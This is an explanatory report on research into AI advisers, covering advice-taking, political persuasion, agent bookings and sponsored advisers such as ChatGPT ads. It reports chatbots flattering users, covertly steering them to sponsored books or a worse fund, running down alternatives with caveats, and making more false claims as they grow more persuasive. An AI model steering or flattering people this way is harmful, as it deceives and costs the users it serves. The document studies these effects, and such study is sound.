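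These experiments took place before ChatGPT came out, and people's expectations of AI have changed a great deal since. Someone who thought in 2022 that a computer couldn't recognise sarcasm may think otherwise now. The numbers are probably more out of date than the principle that people use an adviser more when they expect it to be good at the task.

The type of task may also explain part of the donation result. A painting comes from a particular period, and one investment can be better than another, so an adviser may know something that the person doesn't. How much of £97 to keep depends on what the person values, so there is less reason to defer to anyone. Maier and colleagues mention earlier experiments with mixed results on such questions. In one, advice to behave dishonestly made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In another, human advice led to more generous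 behaviour than AI advice did.

But an AI that argues for one answer can have a large effect on either kind of task, as Claude did with donations. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one plainly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. In Anthropic's trial, professional analysts also mostly chose the option their AI agent favoured. The adviser's aim therefore seems to matter at least as much as the subject.

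### Whether the person asked

Outside experiments, people usually consult a chatbot because they are unsure about something. Participants in the donation experiment could not choose whether to have an adviser, and those in the AI Security Institute trial could choose only the topic.

People in experiments may be less receptive to AI advice than ordinary users, who choose to ask for it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research on human advisers, which found that people were more likely to request advice when they were less confident in their own abilities and when they thought the advice would be good.

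However, unrequested advice can also influence people. NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say I don't know, study finds* reports that seeing an AI's suggestion made people less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, whether or not they had requested the suggestion. Offering them money for correct answers helped little. This is a news summary of a study about factual questions, so it is weak evidence about career changes. But it suggests that an AI answer at the top of a search page could influence people who never meant to ask an AI.

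### What the person already thinks

Of the four explanations, prior opinion best explains the results of the donation experiment. The amount people said they intended to give before talking to an adviser very strongly predicted their final decision. The AI rarely gave them a reason to reconsider. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never challenged a plan outright, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

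An adviser can be popular without changing anyone's plans. People who found their human or AI adviser more agreeable also thought it less manipulative. If the researchers had asked only whether people followed the AI's advice, many could have said yes even though they gave what they had intended to give from the start.

An AI's agreement may still affect people by making them surer of themselves. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's view. After a sycophantic chatbot advised them about a conflict, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. Maier and colleagues object that the human responses behind the 49% figure came mostly from Reddit, where arguing is normal. They made a fairer comparison by using ordinary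 participants in private chats as the human advisers, and the AI was still much more agreeable.

Advice that contradicts people can affect them even when they reject it. In *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, Salvador (2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada ran with 440 people and published in *Decision Support Systems*. Participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the player had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction.

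Participants then saw an estimate they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set it above or below each person's own prediction, so that the two always differed. People were less confident in their predictions afterwards, and confidence fell most among those who rejected the estimate.

Some people's confidence matched their accuracy, meaning that they felt sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. In this group, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice if they were poor judges of their own accuracy.

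Every group in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from being asked the same question twice. The "AI" also gave only a number, whereas a real chatbot would explain its advice, and a person who disagreed could ask why.

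## What makes an AI adviser persuasive?

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a hotel in Lisbon. The agent searches, drops most of the results and lists three hotels. It recommends one, responds when the user objects to the price, and offers to book it. The agent can influence the choice at every step, but researchers have tested some steps far more thoroughly than others.

| Stage | What happens in the hotel search | Evidence that it affects people's choices |
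|---|---|---|
| Options | Most hotels never reach the user | Inferred |
| Order | One of the three comes first | Click and eye-tracking data on ranked lists |
| Facts | The agent mentions the quiet street and the tram stop | Very large experiments, on political opinions |
| Framing | It calls the hotel "good value" | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Objections | It answers the complaint about the price | Experiments, though few test this stage alone |
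| Timing | It offers to book straight after its answer | Little, and no clear effect so far |
| Action | It makes the booking | Inferred |

### Which hotels, and in what order

If the agent leaves out a hotel that the user has never heard of, the user can't choose it. Selection therefore seems like the most powerful stage, though the case for this rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a future that the marketing researcher Jake Teeny imagines, in which a product search returns a few options out of hundreds and an AI also controls how it presents them. How much the user loses depends on what the agent leaves out, and omitting forty noisy hotels by the motorway can help the user.

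Order can matter both when the agent reads the search results and when the user reads the agent's answer. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured how a hotel's place in a list affects how often AI models recommend it. On average, the models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first. Position barely affected most models, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

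People also favour options near the top of a list, as eye-tracking and click records from search engines show. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared independent choices by people and AI agents and found that the people had the stronger position bias. A hotel at the top of a booking site's results may therefore gain a small advantage from the agent's bias and another from the user's, although the user's bias can have less effect on a list of three than on a page of thirty.

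### The facts

The best evidence on what makes an AI's case convincing comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

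On average, the versions of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points in conversations of about nine minutes. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the effect of size was modest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

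To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can match "massive, proprietary AI systems". The small model did match GPT-4o, but a version of GPT-4o was choosing its replies.

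The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological strategies did worse than the bare instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a doorstep technique built on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

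Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so longer or more confident replies may explain part of this. But a later contest also suggests that the amount of information matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it could deliver less information and lost its lead over coached debaters.

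### The cost in accuracy

Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on opinions (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
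| Sending the reply with the highest prediction (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fact-heavy strategy | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o only) |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues found moved opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations using it contained about 22 checkable claims each, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

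The false claims probably didn't persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate ones, for example when they have to produce two dozen facts about rent control. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so today's error rates could be quite different. But a developer who trains a model for persuasion would still need to check how the training affects its accuracy.

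The importance of facts is less clear outside politics. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment on lifestyle choices in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The researchers attribute much of its success to practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), however, reports an experiment with 400 people on choosing a pension portfolio. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no measurable difference to how closely people followed it. This doesn't contradict the political study, because one rationale is much less than nine minutes of argument. Bad reasons can also make advice less persuasive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when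 it justified the advice badly.

The effect of framing is harder to separate from the effect of facts. When Salvi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote sponsored books, many more people chose those books, but the instruction affected the facts the chatbot gave, its tone and its emphasis at once.

### Why personalisation added so little

In the UK political study, giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried several methods, which used people's initial opinions, their reasons for them, and details such as age and party, but none added more than one point. In the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, however, access to users' information raised the share who reported following the advice by about four points.

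Part of the contrast comes from the units. An extra 0.43 points on an average effect of 9.4 is a rise of about 5%, close to the rise of about 6% in reported advice-following. But many people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The share who said so was 14 points higher among people given unpersonalised advice. Personalisation added another four points, which looks substantial next to 14, though it is uncertain.

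The tasks differed too, and this seems the better explanation. The researchers picked the position each political model had to defend, so information about the user could improve the argument but not change the conclusion. A personal adviser can change what it recommends. With the information that someone has a bad knee, it can suggest swimming instead of running, and the person may follow that advice simply because it suits them better.

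The kind of personal information may also matter. According to Kellogg Insight, Teeny suspects that demographic details are too broad to be very useful and that values and preferences would work better. People also reveal a lot about themselves while arguing, which would give even an unpersonalised model information it could use.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same kind of problem, such as poor sleep, and varying whether the adviser has information about the user and whether it can choose its own recommendation. If personalisation works by making the recommendation fit the user better, it should help only the advisers that can choose. If it works through better arguments, it should also help those that have to defend a fixed recommendation. Another group could get replies that mention irrelevant personal details, to test whether people just like to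 feel understood. Researchers would need to observe whether people acted on the advice, since both earlier studies relied on what people said.

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that familiarity may matter more than personal information for some outcomes. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had summaries of earlier conversations, some had the results of a personal questionnaire, and some had neither. Changes in how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, came mainly from repeated use, although personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. Everyone had the same number of sessions, so some of the change may have come from people getting used to the task.

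### Answering objections

Conversations with an AI moved political opinions more than printed messages did, perhaps because users can question the AI's advice in a conversation. But the conversations were also longer and had room for more facts. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports other research in which neither conversations nor customised messages worked better than one basic argument.

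The user's side of the conversation may matter as much as the AI's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with Jung. People discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's view.

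People who thought they were talking to an AI voiced less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing forces people to come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their opinion. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said its position was effectively hard-coded, so they may have seen little point in arguing with it.

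Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation. Telling people that the AI could be persuaded, or asking them to try to persuade their partner, made them argue more and reduced the AI's advantage. The AI also lost its advantage when people received a message they could not answer. These results are good evidence that the AI was more persuasive partly because people argued back less.

An AI adviser can be more persuasive when people think it is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that they believed was either an AI or a human, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, the debate lowered people's confidence in the theory by about 8 points under the AI label and about 14 points under the human one. There was no clear difference in how much the two groups argued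 back, but people saw the supposed human as more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the more trusting people may have remained in that group. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the excluded people had held similar beliefs at the start. But Boissin and colleagues, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no meaningful difference between the labels. Their 955 participants discussed conspiracy theories and other beliefs that most experts reject, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing political view when they thought an AI had presented it.

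The subject of the advice probably explains some of this disagreement. Someone who mildly prefers morning exercise can be willing to listen to an AI, while someone who believes that a government has lied about a virus may care much more about who is giving the advice.

The habit that Tomaino describes may also weaken as people get to know chatbots. A user who has seen one change its position after a single complaint has little reason to think its opinions are fixed. Anthropic's Claude became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear when they pushed back on personal advice. Other models stick to their answers even when they shouldn't. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions for a business case, and the harder they pushed, the harder it defended its original answer. In either case, arguing with the chatbot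 is a poor way to check its advice, and the person in Lisbon would learn more by looking up the price.

### Timing, and making the booking

There is little direct evidence on how timing affects persuasion. The food-ordering assistant Food Genie gave dietary feedback either by interrupting people or by asking their permission at the end, and the two approaches worked about equally well. An agent with access to someone's calendar could choose its moment much better, for example by suggesting a hotel just after the user has booked a flight, and it is reasonable to guess that this would make its advice more persuasive.

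At the last stage, when the agent acts on its own recommendation, people may be more likely to go along with it because doing so takes less effort. Someone who books a hotel by hand has to open the site and see the final price, and may notice a cheaper place next door. If the agent makes the booking, the user may skip all of this, so a weak preference for the hotel is enough for the booking to go ahead. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same recommendation and letting the agent complete the booking for only one of them.

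### What the agent has to work with

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a knowledge-based persuasion model to explain where an agent's persuasive behaviour comes from. Knowledge here means information in the agent's training or instructions, and the model divides it into three kinds. Self-knowledge covers the agent's role, personality and abilities. User-knowledge covers the person's characteristics, preferences and earlier conversations. Context-knowledge covers everything else about the situation, including the subject, the surroundings and which persuasion techniques suit it.

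In this theory, the information shapes what the agent says and how it says it. The user then forms opinions of the message and the agent, and these opinions together determine whether the user's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. In the hotel example, the agent might have an instruction to sound like a seasoned concierge, a record that the user sleeps badly, and a list of which rooms face the street. Its advice to take a room at the back would draw on the sleep record and the room list.

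In a first test, 113 people divided resources in tasks about fitness, nutrition and investment, and could change their choices after talking to an agent based on GPT-4. They moved further towards its recommendation when it had information about them or about the task. Instructing it to be outgoing and assertive had no significant effect. Without information about the task, the agent sometimes made up recommendations.

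In the physiotherapy study that Vonschallen worked on, by contrast, the agent's manner mattered and extra information about the subject did not. Information about the user was therefore the only kind that helped in both studies. The results may differ because one study measured choices and the other measured observers' impressions. For now, the theory is useful as a list of what to vary in experiments, but it can't predict which kind of information will matter most. The first test also left out the theory's middle step, the agent's persuasive behaviour, because Vonschallen and colleagues had no reliable way to measure it.

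### Watching another AI change its mind

An adviser can also be paired with another AI. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site talk to an AI that encouraged them to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu expressed scepticism at first. With some participants it switched to agreeing in the third of five turns, and with others it never did.

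When Yuu came to agree, participants' own acceptance jumped in the same turn. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it agree improved their eating intentions by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it keep resisting.

The results are less impressive when compared with those of people who had no Yuu. The published differences imply that a persuaded Yuu added about 0.27 points if participants had chatted with it first and subtracted about 0.16 if they hadn't, but neither figure was statistically significant. An unpersuaded Yuu had a clear negative effect, of 0.36 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a doubting companion weakens persuasion than that a convinced one strengthens it. It also measured only intentions, since the researchers asked people beforehand how they ate and afterwards how they would like to eat.

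### From the laboratory to everyday life

Researchers pay most participants in experiments on AI persuasion to take part. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at the University of Oxford, begins his argument with this fact in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He therefore expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence, for good and ill, for the foreseeable future.

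Cost estimates support the point about attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is presumably getting voters to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a study, though their participants stayed for an average of seven turns when they could have left after two with full pay.

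There is also good evidence that people hold on to their opinions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that some people stayed close to their initial views even after repeated AI arguments. In the pension experiment, people who started further from the AI's recommendation than others also finished further from it, and the difference was almost as large at the end as at the start.

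Competing sources also limit how persuasive an AI adviser can be. A voter who talks to one party's chatbot will also hear from the other party, and a traveller who asks an AI about Lisbon may have a friend who knows the city. Most experiments don't include anyone who argues against the AI.

These limits multiply, as some invented numbers show. Each percentage in the table applies only to the people who got past the step before.

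| Step | Campaign chatbot | Adviser people already use |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the subject | 2% | 60% |
| Pays attention to the answer | 50% | 90% |
| Changes their mind | 10% | 10% |
| Acts on it | 30% | 50% |
| All four | 0.03% | 2.7% |

The campaign chatbot changes what three out of 10,000 people do. An experiment that paid everyone to talk to it attentively would find an effect on 3% of participants, a hundred times the real share. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would change what only three more people do, and so would doubling the share of people who talk to it from 2% to 4%.

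The everyday adviser changes what 270 people do, although it is no better at changing minds. Most of its advantage comes from the first step, because people already ask it questions. Whether real advisers have this advantage depends on the subject. Far more Americans use chatbots for health than for elections, and in Pew's survey only 8% had asked about elections. If 8% of people ask the adviser instead of 60%, it changes what only 36 people do. Simon's argument therefore remains strong for politics but is weaker for health and shopping.

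The trial of the sales agent Javo comes closest to testing this outside the laboratory, because its 10% gain in revenue per visitor is an average that includes people who ignored the agent. An adviser can evidently succeed at all four steps often enough to matter when it appears where people are already making a decision. However, the visitors had come to a shop, so most were probably interested in buying something.

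Users still bring their own opinions to an adviser, as the experiment on charitable giving showed. But people often ask for advice because they haven't made up their minds, which would make the third step easier for an adviser than for a campaign. An adviser can also weaken the competition from other sources, since someone who reads its summary of the hotel reviews may not read the reviews. A proactive agent can bring up a hotel without being asked.

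## What changes when someone else pays the adviser?

People bring their questions to AI advisers, so a hotel chain or a bank has good reason to pay to influence the answers. The user wants the best option, but the operator may earn more if the user picks a different one. The operator can instruct the adviser to recommend that option, and the user doesn't see the instruction.

Human advisers have the same conflict of interest. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Anagol and colleagues in which insurance agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others on offer. But one line in a system prompt can bias the advice that millions of people get, far more than any of those agents had as customers.

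### How a commission flips a recommendation

An adviser that works only for the user recommends whatever is worth most to the user. An adviser that also works for a sponsor recommends the option with the highest score on this sum:

score = value to the user + (commission weight × commission)

Value to the user is what the option is worth to them in pounds, minus its price. The commission weight is how much the operator cares about a pound of its own income compared with a pound of benefit to the user. An operator with a weight of 0 ignores commissions, and one with a weight of 1 cares equally about its own income and the user's benefit.

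Suppose someone asks for a suitcase, and only two are suitable.

| | Suitcase A | Suitcase B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | £50 | £46 |
| Commission | £1 | £9 |
| Score with a weight of 0 | 50 | 46 |
| Score with a weight of 0.25 | 50.25 | 48.25 |
| Score with a weight of 1 | 51 | 55 |

The recommendation changes from A to B when the weight exceeds 0.5, which is the £4 difference in value divided by the £8 difference in commission. The user then loses £4 and the operator gains £8. Only the difference between commissions matters, so if both suitcases paid £9, commission would not affect the recommendation.

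With a weight of 1, the adviser would never recommend a suitcase that was more than £8 worse for the user. An adviser with a moderate weight therefore gives honest advice when one option is clearly better and steers people only when the options are close. Steering is also hardest to spot in those close cases. Suitcase B, for example, is a decent suitcase and may be the better one for someone who packs heavy boots.

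A user can't tell from one recommendation how much weight the adviser gave to commissions. The operator could measure this by asking the same question many times with the commissions swapped. Competition gives operators a reason to keep the weight low, since users can leave an adviser that serves them badly, but only if they notice the problem.

### The bookshop experiment

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people notice. In early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing purely on merit should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

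One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One version showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but the researchers labeled those books "Sponsored" and warned people that the chatbot would promote some books. The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

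| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The small rise from the search page to the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. The five models did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded people.

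The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Scores were low mostly because so many people noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the chatbot told to persuade reported any, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

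Hiding the persuasion made it less effective for the sponsor, because the models hid it mainly by persuading less. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell by about 20 percentage points but was still twice what chance would produce. Only 14.6% of people reported any bias.

### Running down the alternatives

The transcripts show how the chatbots promoted sponsored books. They used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and few others, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They also added caveats and warnings to the other books, or described them in flat, unappealing terms. Outright false claims were rare, and were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books.

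The techniques most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Praise tailored to the reader had a weaker association. The experiment didn't control when the models used each technique, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. But it suggests that checking an adviser's claims about the product it recommends is a weak defence, because a shopper could confirm every claim about the sponsored book and still be misled about the other four on the screen.

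### Why sales did not rise

After choosing a book, people could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference among the five groups. Salvi and colleagues had expected the chatbots to increase this share. They take the result as a sign that the persuasion really convinced people, since those who had been talked into a book gave it up no more often than anyone else.

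People may have been easy to steer simply because the choice mattered little to them. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and the system offered titles that matched each request, so a random sponsored book was probably about as good as the rest. Most people also preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which one they got.

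If shops got the same result, sponsors would gain mostly at the expense of other publishers, and the total number of books sold would stay the same. The sales agent Javo did raise a shop's total revenue, but it was meant to sell anything the shop had rather than favor one brand over another.

### A fund that is worse whatever happens

The bookshop experiment couldn't show how much harm a paid adviser does, because nobody can say which novel was the right one. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by using two imaginary funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final balance. Fund B charged 6 units on each payment and 3% of the final balance.

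An investor paying in *x* units each period would end up with:

- Fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × growth
- Fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate, so growth can't change which one is better. On a payment of 100 units, A returns 89.18 units multiplied by the growth factor and B returns 91.18, so B is better whether the market rises or falls. On a payment of 45 units, A is better, with 39.13 against B's 37.83. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. Participants fixed their payment before they saw the exact fees, so each of them had one right answer, regardless of their attitude to risk.

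The researchers then randomly chose which fund the adviser would promote. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which found the better fund in 99% of test cases when asked neutrally, so bad advice in the experiment came from the instruction to promote a particular fund rather than from poor arithmetic.

Without an adviser, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The table shows how that share changed with each adviser.

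| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a stated interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots influenced people more than ordinary people did, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. The gap between chatbots and professional financial advisers was smaller, and when both promoted the worse fund, it could easily be chance. When paid to promote the worse fund, professionals did nearly as much damage as the chatbots, and ordinary people did about half as much. But a bank can give all its customers a chatbot far more cheaply than a human adviser. Bank of America says its assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, although Erica gives prewritten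 replies and does not run on a language model.

Financial literacy did not fully protect people from a chatbot promoting the wrong fund. People who paid in larger amounts, for whom Fund B was better, tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When a chatbot promoted Fund A, only about 48% did. Some may have been relying on a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer, such as choosing the lower percentage fee. A chatbot could talk them out of that more easily than out of a calculation.

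### Bad deals that felt fair

A user can also do badly because their agent is weaker than the one it negotiates with. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025 Claude interviewed them about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

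Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and honored the deals from only one. In that copy, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. In two of the other copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

The weaker agents got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also made about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no reliable effect.

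Yet people rated the deals as equally fair. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, and they saw both sets of results without knowing which model produced which. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and eleven preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

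The participants in *Project Deal* were volunteers from an AI company trading second-hand goods with colleagues, and most people would easily accept a difference of a couple of dollars on a used lamp as fair. The participants might have checked the price of a car more carefully. Nobody had paid the agents to favour anyone. But an operator that steers people towards slightly worse options causes the same kind of small loss, and *Project Deal* suggests that satisfaction ratings would not reveal it.

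### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT has carried ads since 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began with American adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, while people on more expensive plans see no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August.

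OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer. In the suitcase example, this would mean that the commission has zero weight in the answer and OpenAI sells only the space beside it. When the test began, OpenAI also kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from anyone it believed to be under 18. Leaving out health is a real sacrifice, since health was the most common subject when people asked Claude for personal guidance.

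OpenAI matches ads to the current topic, past chats and the ads a person has responded to before, so someone looking up recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions for the ad space. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, but they still benefit from people's chats because OpenAI's system uses the chats to match the ads.

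If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT is much closer to the neutral chatbot in the bookshop than to the persuasive one. An outsider could partly test whether OpenAI is keeping it by asking the same questions on a plan with ads and a plan without. This would reveal answers that change when ads are present, but would miss any bias towards advertisers that both plans share.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. These findings can't show that the answers are independent. In the bookshop study, people rated their experience better with every chatbot than with the search page, even when the chatbot was secretly steering them.

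OpenAI has since moved closer to selling persuasion itself. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and runs them separately from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. The closest comparison in the bookshop experiment is the labelled chatbot, with which more than half of people chose a sponsored book. The match isn't exact, because someone who has clicked an ad already knows which company is selling to them.

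The following month, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and seems to be preparing them for its Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build these ads, which would be matched to context from several messages. The listing is evidence of a plan that Google could still change.

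Amazon has a more direct interest in what people buy than a company that sells ad space beside its assistant's answers. That company is paid when people look or click, whatever they decide afterwards. Amazon runs the shop in which its assistant gives advice and earns from the purchase, so it has a reason to make the assistant close the sale.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will remain free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, because the company wants it to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Being free of ads is also a selling point against ChatGPT. Companies have changed their minds about this before, as Salvi and colleagues point out: firms now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

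A promise about Claude's own app is also weak evidence of what the model does elsewhere, because other companies build products on the same models and write their own system prompts. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the five models in the bookshop, promoted sponsored books about as effectively as the others. Greubel and colleagues also cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which commercial incentives led language models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict of interest. Someone choosing an adviser therefore needs to know who operates it as well as which model it uses.

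### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure, which the law sometimes requires. A company can disclose that the adviser is an AI, that a sponsor is paying, or that the adviser has instructions to persuade. Each disclosure gives the user different information, and researchers have to some extent tested them separately.

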